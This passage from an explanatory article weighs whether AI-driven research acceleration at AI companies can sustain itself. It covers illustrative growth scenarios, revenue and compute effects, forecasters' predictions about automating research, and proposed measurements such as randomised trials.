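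| Points gained in the year to October | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper exponential | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 10 | 19 | 36 | 69 |
| S-curve | 10 | 19 | 12 | 4 |

The first two years are identical in all three rows. Another year or two of data would separate these examples, but even a third year of acceleration wouldn't show that the loop could sustain itself. The growth rate would have to keep rising while outside inputs stayed constant, and Anthropic's inputs were still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but progress may still depend on compute continuing to grow at its usual rate.

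Some inputs to research can't keep growing as they have. If the share of research compute that OpenAI uses to run coding models is now above 1%, it can't grow another 100-fold, because it can't exceed 100%. Part of the recent acceleration could come from a one-time shift of chips towards running coding models.

Revenue growth has a similar problem. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, so this could strengthen the loop. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year while another starts at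 1 and grows tenfold a year, their combined growth rises from 3.6-fold in the first year to 6.7-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### How forecasters responded

The size of the acceleration surprised several people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A doubling on one company's index makes these probabilities look low, though it doesn't settle the question.

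Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could get in the way. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

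These forecasts are about automation, which Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from self-sustaining acceleration. The share of research that Claude leads can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off, whatever happens to the pace of progress.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the missing numbers, especially how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing and how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model helps research. For example, a company could give Opus 4.7 to some research teams and Opus 4.8 to others, then compare their progress. Research output varies so much between teams that a 15% difference would be hard to detect, so models several ECI points apart would give a clearer test.
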